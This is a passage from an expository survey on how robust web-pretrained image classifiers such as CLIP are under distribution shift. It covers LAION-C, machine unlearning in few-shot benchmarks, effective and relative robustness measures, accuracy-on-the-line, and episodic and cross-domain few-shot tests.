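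CLIP generalises to drawings to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on sets with 200 to 1,000 classes, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the photographs-only models were much closer in effective robustness to ImageNet-trained networks than to ordinary CLIP.

Removing renditions made almost no difference to effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so CLIP's advantage on these datasets must come from something else in the web photographs. They may include many odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms, which would be another kind of domain contamination, but no one in this study filtered those out.

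### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Blur and noise may be familiar to web-trained models, so Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test them on distortions that hardly anyone puts online. They took 273 ImageNet validation images for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, and applied each of six artificial distortions to every image at five strengths, producing about 131,000 test images.

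The LAION-C paper offers three kinds of evidence that its dataset is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. First, the web search mentioned above found many images with ImageNet-C-like damage. Second, the Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION's images was about 70 for LAION-C, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Third, models perform worse on LAION-C. This last point is weak evidence because a dataset can be hard without being unfamiliar, as ImageNet-A showed.

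A distortion could also be hard because it destroys the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 distorted training images. Its accuracy on the vertical-lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and it also improved on the other five distortions, so most of the images still contain enough information to identify the object.

They then compared 58 vision models with people. Nineteen students sat in a dark cabin and saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 images, for 11,400 answers in total. The scores below are averages over the five strengths.

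| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent lines | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% |
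| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%. The average participant scored 47.0%. The best human results average 55.2%, but this figure is generous because it combines the best person's score on each distortion, and each person saw only some of the distortions. People were still ahead on Mosaic and, by half a point, on Glitched. A few years earlier, people had beaten models by a wide margin on distorted images.

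So web-trained models can handle at least some kinds of damage that were probably absent from their training data, and the argument at the start of this section can't fully explain their robustness. However, they don't see as people do, and their mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's. At the strongest setting, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models then rely on the remaining background. A wildlife team may not entirely want a classifier that identifies an agouti from the forest around it.

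### What pre-training can and cannot fix

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pre-training data improves robustness almost only by covering more kinds of image. They separate two reasons why a classifier fails after a shift. It may extrapolate poorly when the test images contain something new, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs. It may also have learned a bias in the training set, such as a spurious correlation between agoutis and a fallen log. They say pre-training helps with the first problem and does little for the second.

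They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Let $W_{\text{ref}}$ be the space of feature combinations that the training examples cover, and $w_{\text{init}}$ the weights before training on the task. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training, then ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training examples. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions the examples never cover. Suppose one feature measures the shape of an animal and another measures infrared glow, which is zero in every daytime photograph. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's value, so training on daytime photographs never changes the weight on glow. This doesn't affect the classifier's answers on other daytime photographs, but it can at night. If pre-training left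 the starting weight at zero, the glow has no effect, while a random starting weight of 3 could let the glow determine the answer. The fallen log, by contrast, appears in the training photographs, so training sets its weight regardless of the starting value.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't spell this out, but the theorem suggests that a few-shot classifier depends heavily on its starting weights, because sixteen training images cover at most sixteen directions in a 768-dimensional feature space. The proof doesn't carry over exactly, because it assumes that the training error has a minimum. With very few images, a linear classifier can usually separate the classes perfectly, and the error then keeps shrinking as the weights grow, without reaching a minimum.

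Real networks aren't linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also made four altered versions of ImageNet. In two of them, the test images contained nothing new. One had a colour tint that went with certain classes in training but not in testing, and the other changed how common the classes were. In the other two, the test images were upside down or had tints that never occurred in training. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness on the first two versions and a good deal on the others. The same pattern appeared within ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where pre-training helped much more on the images that looked least like ImageNet.

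ImageNet-V2 contains little that is new, so by this reasoning pre-training shouldn't help much there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 78 networks trained only on ImageNet to work out what accuracy to expect, then tested 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest of these had a billion weights and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. The best of the 55 was only 1.80 points above the expected accuracy.

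This appears to conflict with Fang and colleagues, who report that CLIP loses about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. But their figure is for zero-shot CLIP, and the 55 models were all fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness shrank almost steadily during fine-tuning. The limit of 1.80 points may therefore reflect heavy fine-tuning as much as pre-training, and a lightly adapted few-shot classifier could do better.

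Better-chosen labelled images can correct bias, and a few may be enough. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier for hair colour tends to rely on gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs, all of women, and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, measured by accuracy on each model's worst combination of gender and hair colour. Pre-training enabled the model to generalise from women to men. A wildlife team could similarly label agoutis photographed by several cameras instead of forty at the same log, and include pictures of the log without an agouti.

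### Few-shot tests on classes the model already knows

In few-shot tests, the same question applies to classes instead of styles. A method might adapt CLIP to 120 dog breeds with a few pictures of each and score 75%. CLIP's pre-training data almost certainly included captioned pictures of those breeds, so the labelled images may have added little to what it had already learned. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) point out in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* that such a score poorly predicts how the method would perform on an emerging disease or a new type of harmful AI-generated image.

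They can't retrain CLIP without dogs, because its data are private and the cost would be enormous. Instead they make it forget, with a technique called selective synaptic dampening. For each weight $\theta_i$ they estimate $F^{f}_i$, how strongly the weight affects the model's error on the images to forget, and $F^{r}_i$, the same for a set of images to remember. If $F^{f}_i > \alpha F^{r}_i$, they shrink the weight:

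$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F^{r}_i}{F^{f}_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how selective the shrinking is, and $\lambda$ sets how strong it is. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that matters ten times as much for the dogs as for everything else shrinks to a tenth of its size.

Kravets and colleagues did this separately for seven datasets, including dog breeds, cars, aircraft and flowers, then ran 13 existing few-shot methods with 1 to 16 images per class. The methods lost about 55 points on average. CoOp, a prompt-learning method, fell from an average of 71.4% to 15.3%.

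A drop that large could mean that the procedure damaged more than intended. The unlearned models lost only about 0.6 to 3 points on five other datasets, but those cover food, satellite images, textures, scenes and plant diseases, so they wouldn't reveal damage to features such as those for fur, which a model needs to relearn dog breeds.

Kravets and colleagues propose a new method, SEPRES, that gives a better idea of what survived unlearning. It adds freely trainable vectors to CLIP's text vectors. With 16 images per class, it averaged 76.9% on the same unlearned models, compared with 22.0% for CoOp. The models evidently still held enough information to tell the classes apart, so CoOp's low score is partly due to its inability to use that information.

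They also made an oracle check, a comparison with models that never saw the classes. They trained small CLIP-style models on ImageNet with either the dogs, the birds or the vehicles left out, and compared these with models that had trained on all of ImageNet and then unlearned the same group. The table gives few-shot accuracy on the missing group.

| Missing group | CoOp, never seen | CoOp, unlearned | SEPRES, never seen | SEPRES, unlearned |
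|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 2.6% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Birds | 1.9% | 4.7% | 17.5% | 34.7% |
| Vehicles | 4.3% | 5.6% | 19.9% | 24.2% |

Kravets and colleagues regard the two conditions as similar. If anything, the unlearned models are easier to adapt, which suggests that some knowledge of the classes remained and that unlearning did no extra harm. But the check isn't very sensitive. These small models got only about half of the remaining ImageNet classes right, and all 13 existing methods scored below 14% in both conditions, which left little room for a difference. A CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs without any dogs would still represent wolves, foxes and fur well, and might easily learn the breeds from a few pictures. The 15.3% figure shows that familiar classes matter a lot, but it's an uncertain estimate of how CoOp would do on new ones.

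The September 2026 study *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* avoided unlearning by training its models from scratch. It used eight datasets of handwriting, historical symbols, music notation, medical scans and everyday photographs, with 1, 5 or 10 labelled images for each of 5 or 20 classes. Pre-training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points over no pre-training, compared with 23.75 points for pre-training on a different dataset. The study treats the 9.66-point difference as a bias in the usual tests, where models are pre-trained and tested on the same kind of image.

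For the two sets of everyday photographs, the difference was only 2 to 3 points, so the bias mostly affects specialised images. The average also includes some poor matches, such as pre-training on medical scans for a test on handwriting. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, with 20 classes and five images per class, pre-training on other Omniglot characters gave 61.7%. The other datasets gave 53.8% on average, but the best of them gave 72.6%, so pre-training on a well-chosen dataset from another domain can work better than pre-training on the same domain.

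Fine-tuning on the few labelled images also added more after pre-training on a different dataset (7.7 points) than after pre-training on the same one (1.4 points). These experiments used small networks and images of 40 by 40 pixels, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a model like CLIP.

### Does it matter where a good score comes from?

A practitioner might reasonably not care about this. An ecologist who wants to sort a century of field sketches by species has no reason to mind if CLIP can do it because the web is full of animal drawings. Adding drawings to the training data is a good way to get a classifier that recognises drawings, and the mixtures of Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that it lowers accuracy on photographs only slightly.

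This is right for domain contamination, because drawings in the training data also help the classifier label new drawings. Sample contamination, however, can raise the test score above the classifier's accuracy on new images. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of new sketches correctly, and a fifth of the test sketches are copies from its pre-training data, all of which it labels correctly. Its test score will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, eight points higher than its accuracy on the ecologist's own sketches.

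The cause of a score also matters to anyone using it to predict results on a different kind of image. If CLIP scores 77.8% on ImageNet-R largely because it saw many renditions in pre-training, a wildlife team can infer very little from that score about infrared photographs from a new camera, which are rare on the web. The team would learn more by labelling a few hundred photographs from such a camera and testing the model on them. As long as those photographs have never been online, the pre-training data can't contain copies of them, and the score will still reflect whatever the model learned about animals at night during pre-training, as it should.

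## How robustness is measured

If the wildlife team is choosing between two finished classifiers, it should pick the one with the higher accuracy at the new cameras. But researchers usually want to know whether a training method makes classifiers less sensitive to a shift, and OOD accuracy is a poor guide to that. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one classifier with 80% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy, and another with 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

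The drop from ID to OOD accuracy is also misleading, because it depends on the classifier's ID accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random has no drop, and neither does zero-shot CLIP on Camelyon17, where Singh and colleagues measured 50.5% accuracy at the training hospitals and 51.6% at a new one.

The drop also varies among classifiers that work properly. The values below come from a curve that Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fitted to the accuracies of many ordinary models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021).

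| ImageNet accuracy (ID) | Expected ImageNet-V2 accuracy (OOD) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 21.9% | 8.1 points |
| 60% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7 points |

All four classifiers are typical for their level of accuracy, yet the largest drop is five times the smallest. In few-shot work, ID accuracy rises steeply with the number of labelled images, so going from one image per class to five can widen the drop even if the classifier is no less robust.

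### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed comparing a model's OOD accuracy with the OOD accuracy that is normal for its ID accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a set of "standard" models, which nobody has tried to make especially robust, and measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each.
2. Convert every accuracy $x$ with the logit function, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$.
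3. Fit a straight line to the converted values: $\text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = w\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}) + b$.
4. Convert the line back into accuracies, which gives a curve $\beta$:

$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,\text{logit}(x)+b)}}$$

The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above or below this curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

The logit is used because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, while a straight line can. It stretches the scale near both ends, so going from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. It also improves the fit. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, Andreassen and colleagues report an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.984 with plain accuracies and 0.996 with logits. The probit, which is the inverse of the $\Phi$ function in the difficulty model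 of Recht and colleagues, gives 0.995.

Singh and colleagues fitted such curves for few-shot classification. Their standard models use encoders pre-trained only on ImageNet, with training sets that range from very small to complete. Their paper gives the logit as $\ln\frac{1}{1-x}$, but only the formula above reproduces their results.

On ImageNet, their fit has $w = 0.825$ and $b = -1.609$. Zero-shot CLIP has an ID accuracy of 67.93% and an average OOD accuracy of 57.37% on the five shifted sets. The expected OOD accuracy follows from the first number:

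$$\text{logit}(0.6793) = 0.751$$

$$0.825 \times 0.751 - 1.609 = -0.990$$

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.990}} = 27.1\%$$

The effective robustness is 57.37 − 27.1 = 30.3 points, far more than the maximum of about two points that Taori and colleagues had found on ImageNet-V2 among models more accurate than a ResNet-50.

ImageNet-A may account for a good part of those 30 points. Zero-shot CLIP gets about half of ImageNet-A right, which adds ten points to its average over five datasets. But Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, because its makers kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A single smooth curve can't describe such a sharp change in slope, and most few-shot classifiers are less accurate than ResNet-50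 on ImageNet.

### Relative robustness

A model can be above the curve and still be a poor choice. Suppose a new training method lowers ID accuracy from 80% to 40% and OOD accuracy from 60% to 35%. If the curve predicts 25% OOD accuracy for a model with 40% ID accuracy, the method has an effective robustness of +10 points, even though it made the model less accurate on both distributions.

Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure. Researchers call any change meant to improve robustness an intervention. If $f'$ is the model with the intervention and $f$ is the reference model without it, relative robustness is the difference in their OOD accuracy:

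$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

An intervention improves robustness only if $\rho$ and $\tau$ are both positive.

The camera-trap photographs in iWildCam show why the rule needs both. Singh and colleagues fit a line to this dataset with $w = 0.850$ and $b = -0.496$. Zero-shot CLIP scores 9.67% at the old cameras and 16.82% at the new ones. The logit of 0.0967 is −2.234, so the line predicts a logit of 0.850 × (−2.234) − 0.496 = −2.395 at the new cameras, or an accuracy of about 8.4%. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore about +8.5 points.

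For relative robustness, the reference is an MSN model with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, trained on photographs from the old cameras. The result depends heavily on how many photographs it had:

| Training photographs for the reference | Reference accuracy at new cameras | Relative robustness of zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,370 | 14.2% | +2.6 points |
| 12,973 | 21.3% | −4.4 points |
| 25,931 | 23.5% | −6.6 points |
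| 129,809 | 40.0% | −23.2 points |

Effective robustness is +8.5 in every row because CLIP and the curve stay the same. Zero-shot CLIP improves robustness under the two-part rule for a team with 1,370 labelled photographs, but not for a team with 12,973. The positive effective robustness is real in the narrow sense that CLIP never trained on photographs from the old cameras, so it had learned nothing specific to them that could fail at the new ones. But a team with all 129,809 photographs would lose more than half its accuracy by switching to CLIP.

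A weakness of relative robustness is that it depends on the choice of reference model. On Camelyon17 with 1,500 images per class, MSN scored 79.1% at the new hospital and DINO 86.4%. A method that reached 82% would have a relative robustness of +2.9 points against MSN and −4.4 against DINO. A paper that reports a gain should therefore also give the reference model's accuracy.

### How far above the curve is far enough

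Standard models don't lie exactly on the curve, so a small positive $\rho$ may mean nothing. Singh and colleagues measure the scatter with the residuals $r_k$, the vertical distances of the $n$ standard models from the fitted line on the logit scale:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k^2}{n-2}}$$

They then raise the line by one such standard deviation, from $w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$ to $w\,\text{logit}(x) + b + d$, and convert it back into accuracies. An intervention is "significant" if its OOD accuracy is above the raised curve and its relative robustness is positive. To count as significant for a dataset overall, it must meet both conditions with the full training set and with most of the small ones.

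For zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, where the scatter is $d = 0.136$, the required OOD accuracy rises from 27.1% to 29.9%, which CLIP easily exceeds. The scatter on Camelyon17 is about twice as large, at $d = 0.268$, so a model with 85% ID accuracy needs 81.7% OOD accuracy, 4.3 points above the unraised curve.

This test is lenient, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about one standard model in six would be above the raised line by chance. The test also doesn't directly measure how much the result would change if the team had labeled different photographs, which could be a lot with one image per class.

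### The straight line behind the measure

Effective robustness relies on ordinary models falling close to a line. Taori and colleagues established this by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The line fitted to the 78 standard models had an $R^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" mainly examined whether robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and blur, carries over to natural shifts, and found that it mostly doesn't. Among non-standard models, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For tiny malicious pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, though not reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes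 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while a ResNet-101 trained on JFT, a private Google collection of 300 million images, lost 0.2.

The same study also found that effective and relative robustness can disagree. On a test of whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist malicious pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. These models were steadier from frame to frame, but an ordinary ResNet-50 was right more often on the worst frames.

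In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same line on other datasets, using more than 3,000 models. They found it on satellite images ($R^2$ = 0.984) and on several test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. On iWildCam, models pre-trained on ImageNet followed one line ($R^2$ = 0.881), and models trained from scratch followed another much more loosely ($R^2$ = 0.536). A model's effective robustness can therefore depend on which standard models are used to fit the line.

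For few-shot work, the most useful result in both studies is that a smaller training set moves a model along the line, not off it. Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set by factors of up to 32, and Miller and colleagues went down to 1% of CIFAR-10. The smallest sets still had about 40 and 50 images per class, respectively, and the networks weren't few-shot classifiers built on a large pre-trained encoder. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that a one-shot classifier falls on the same line as its fully trained counterpart.

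Nobody has a complete explanation for the line. Older theory only limits how far apart ID and OOD accuracy can be, and allows any pattern within that limit. The difficulty model of Recht and colleagues does produce a line. If a shift makes all images harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. Miller and colleagues prove something similar for two classes whose feature vectors form round, bell-shaped clouds. Suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. Then any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction satisfies

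$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

The approximation improves as the number of features grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost certainly nearly irrelevant to the classifier. The proof also suggests that models can deviate from the line if their pre-training data contains information about the direction of the shift, since the classifier is then no longer independent of that direction.

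The theory predicts that the linear relationship will weaken if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Ordinary random noise changes their shape because it is equally strong in every direction, while the variation in real pictures is not. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was only 0.44 with ordinary noise, but 0.93 with noise that varied in the same way as the pictures.

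### When the line fails or reverses

Camelyon17 is the best-known failure among natural shifts. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Singh and colleagues' fit has an $R^2$ of 0.50 on Camelyon17, compared with 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.96 on iWildCam.

The curve gives odd results on Camelyon17. With $w = 0.325$ and $b = 0.665$, it assigns an expected OOD accuracy of 66% to a model that performs at chance on images from the training hospitals. Zero-shot CLIP is close to chance both there and at the OOD hospitals, so it gets an effective robustness of −14.6 points. Singh and colleagues advise prioritizing relative robustness when the fit is this poor, since that measure doesn't use the curve.

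Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) go further in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, arguing that higher ID accuracy can come with lower OOD accuracy. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for 1 to 10 passes through the data and with ten random starts each. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so they also trained sets of 24 heads together, with a penalty that pushed each head to rely on different features. These heads covered a much wider range, over which OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

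The likely cause is a feature, such as stain colour, that helps at the training hospitals but misleads elsewhere. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature can reduce ID error while increasing OOD error. They found reversals to varying degrees in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the usual link between bird type and background breaks down.

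Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the reversal because of how they selected models. Many trained every model for the same length of time, or kept only the version with the best ID accuracy, and so excluded models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. When Teney and colleagues restricted their own data to models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the reversal disappeared and the points formed a vertical band.

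This doesn't overturn the linear trend on ImageNet, and Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common reversals are. But a researcher has to check the fit on each dataset before using effective robustness. Noisy data are one warning sign, because *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noise combined with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. Koh and colleagues reported that some of iWildCam's camera-trap labels are wrong, although the fit on that dataset is still good.

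Checking the fit favours some test sets over others. Teney and colleagues suggest that clean rising lines occur under mild shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, and break down as more features become misleading. If researchers keep only the datasets with a high $R^2$, they may remove the tests that would expose a classifier's reliance on a stain or a fallen log. A clean line can also occur under a practical shift, as it does on iWildCam. But a good fit shows only that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy for the models in the sample, not that the test set covers the failures a user should worry about. On datasets without a linear trend, researchers can still report plain OOD accuracy and relative robustness.

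### Is the baseline fair to models with other training data?

The curve treats one test set as in-distribution (ID) for every model, but ImageNet's test set isn't really ID for CLIP, which learned from web pictures. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr pictures, using ImageNet-V2 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC.

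A model does relatively badly on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, so the curve predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model can easily exceed.

Shi and colleagues propose using two ID test sets, one for each source of training data, and fitting a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x, y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b)}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two sets. YFCC and the web collection LAION have captions but no class labels, so their labels come from matching captions to ImageNet's class names. The table gives average effective robustness over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

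| Models | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trained on YFCC | +2.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 14 trained on LAION | +6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION | +22.6 points | +1.3 points |

A plane has one more parameter than a line, so it will always fit the models it was fitted to at least as well as a line does. The last row is better evidence because Shi and colleagues didn't use the downloaded models in the fit. They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for both kinds of ID accuracy.

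Whether that conclusion matters depends on the question being asked. A test set drawn from LAION probably contains some drawings, as LAION does. Accuracy on it therefore already includes part of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-Sketch, and the plane subtracts that part. Subtracting it is right for a researcher asking whether CLIP's training method gives robustness beyond what its data provide. But an ecologist who trains on photographs and classifies sketches wants to know whether an adapted CLIP will beat an ordinary classifier of equal accuracy on photographs, and one ID test set is enough for that.

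The two-test method also requires the training data, and the original CLIP's training data are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the 30.3 points on ImageNet would remain. Singh and colleagues partly avoid the problem by treating CLIP as an intervention rather than as one of the standard models. This keeps CLIP from influencing the curve, but they still judge it by its ImageNet accuracy.

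### Effective robustness can fade during fine-tuning

Effective robustness changes during training, so a single value describes a model only at the point when it was measured. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on JFT on ImageNet and measured them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose and then declined. On ImageNet-V2 it disappeared by the end of fine-tuning, while on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet some remained. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

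At its peak, partway through fine-tuning, the best network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every model in the comparison group got wrong, or 237 images. Ordinary models tend to misclassify the same images, which helps to explain why their accuracies fall on the same line. The partly fine-tuned network's errors followed a different pattern, but its predictions became more like those of the other models by the end of fine-tuning.

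Andreassen and colleagues tried to prevent networks from losing effective robustness during fine-tuning. In one attempt, they mixed ImageNet pictures back in while fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the added pictures, but it kept no more of its effective robustness.

ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness declined, so the decline is less serious than it sounds. Relative to the curve from the start of this section, a half-trained model with 60% ID and 52% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of 4.9 points. If it finished training at 80% and 68.8%, its effective robustness would be zero, but it would be almost 17 points more accurate on the shifted images, and most users would prefer it. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise reports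 only a slight decline in OOD robustness after training has converged, and attributes it to ordinary overfitting.

Because $\rho$ fades as fine-tuning continues, comparisons between methods are unreliable if one of them stopped training earlier. A few-shot method that takes only a few small steps from the pre-trained weights may have a high $\rho$ simply because its weights have changed little. A paper can guard against this by reporting ID and OOD accuracy alongside $\rho$ and stating its criterion for stopping training.

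### One strength of shift is not enough

Most natural test sets offer a single degree of shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested how models perform when the shift is slightly stronger. They added random noise at ten increasing levels to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained small networks on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, using standard training and more than 20 methods designed to generalise to new conditions. For each method, they picked the three models that did best at level 4 and tested them at the next two levels.

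| Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Mixup, which trains on blends of images | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| CAD, another generalisation method | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |

CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than ten points behind at level 6, a gap that testing only at level 4 would have missed. Picking the best models at level 4 exaggerates the fall somewhat, because some of them probably did well there by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a loss of 30 points in one step. A larger network, a ResNet-50, was more robust with standard training, but its accuracy still fell from 97.4% to 54.8% over the two steps.

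Noisy digits differ greatly from wildlife photographs, and these networks had no pre-training. But Li and colleagues report that CLIP models adapted to a new task can also be very sensitive to a mild shift of a kind that was rare in pre-training. Dünkel and colleagues also saw rankings change with shift strength on their generated images. When a test set has graded strengths, a researcher can calculate $\rho$ and $\tau$ at each strength. Natural shifts are rarely graded, but a team could group its new cameras by how much their pictures differ from those of the old cameras, and report each group separately.

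### Measuring without labels

The measures described so far require labelled OOD images, which a team with few labels may not have. Several methods instead estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled images. One learns a confidence threshold on labelled ID images, then takes the share of new images above that threshold as the estimated accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mainly tested, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

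## How few-shot classifiers are tested

Effective and relative robustness are both calculated from accuracies, which few-shot researchers measure with several quite different tests. Each test involves pre-training images, a few labelled images, and test images. The distribution can shift between the pre-training and labelled images, or between the labelled and test images. Test images are OOD, in the sense used so far, only in the second case, but researchers speak of robustness in both.

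### Episodic tests

An episodic test repeats a miniature classification task many times. Each repetition is an episode, and an "N-way K-shot" episode has N classes with K labelled images each. A program runs the test as follows:

1. It picks N classes at random, usually five, from classes that the model's makers kept out of training.
2. It picks K images of each class, usually one or five. These labelled images are the support set.
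3. It picks more images of the same classes, often 15 of each. These are the query set.
4. It adapts the classifier to the support set and records its accuracy on the query set.
5. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of episodes and averages the accuracies.

Researchers often draw episodes from miniImageNet, which has 60,000 images in 100 ImageNet classes. They use 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, the classifier gets one labelled image from each of five classes and then classifies 75 other images from those classes. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

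The prototypical network, or ProtoNet, is a simple classifier for such tests. It averages the feature vectors of each class's support images and assigns a query image to the class with the nearest average.

The program draws the support and query images from the same source, so there is no distribution shift between them. The classes are new to the model, but the photographs are in a familiar style. A high score therefore shows that the model can learn new classes from a few pictures, but not whether it can handle drawings or pictures from new cameras.

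### Cross-domain few-shot tests

Cross-domain tests also use episodes, but build them from a different kind of image than the model was trained on. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) defines the setting as one in which the training and target data have different image distributions and no classes in common.

Their benchmark starts from a model trained on ImageNet photographs and has four targets, which they rank by how much the images resemble ordinary photographs:

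| Target | Images | Perspective | Natural scene | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | Diseased plants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EuroSAT | Satellite views | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISIC2018 | Skin lesions | No | No | Yes |
| ChestX | Chest X-rays | No | No | No |

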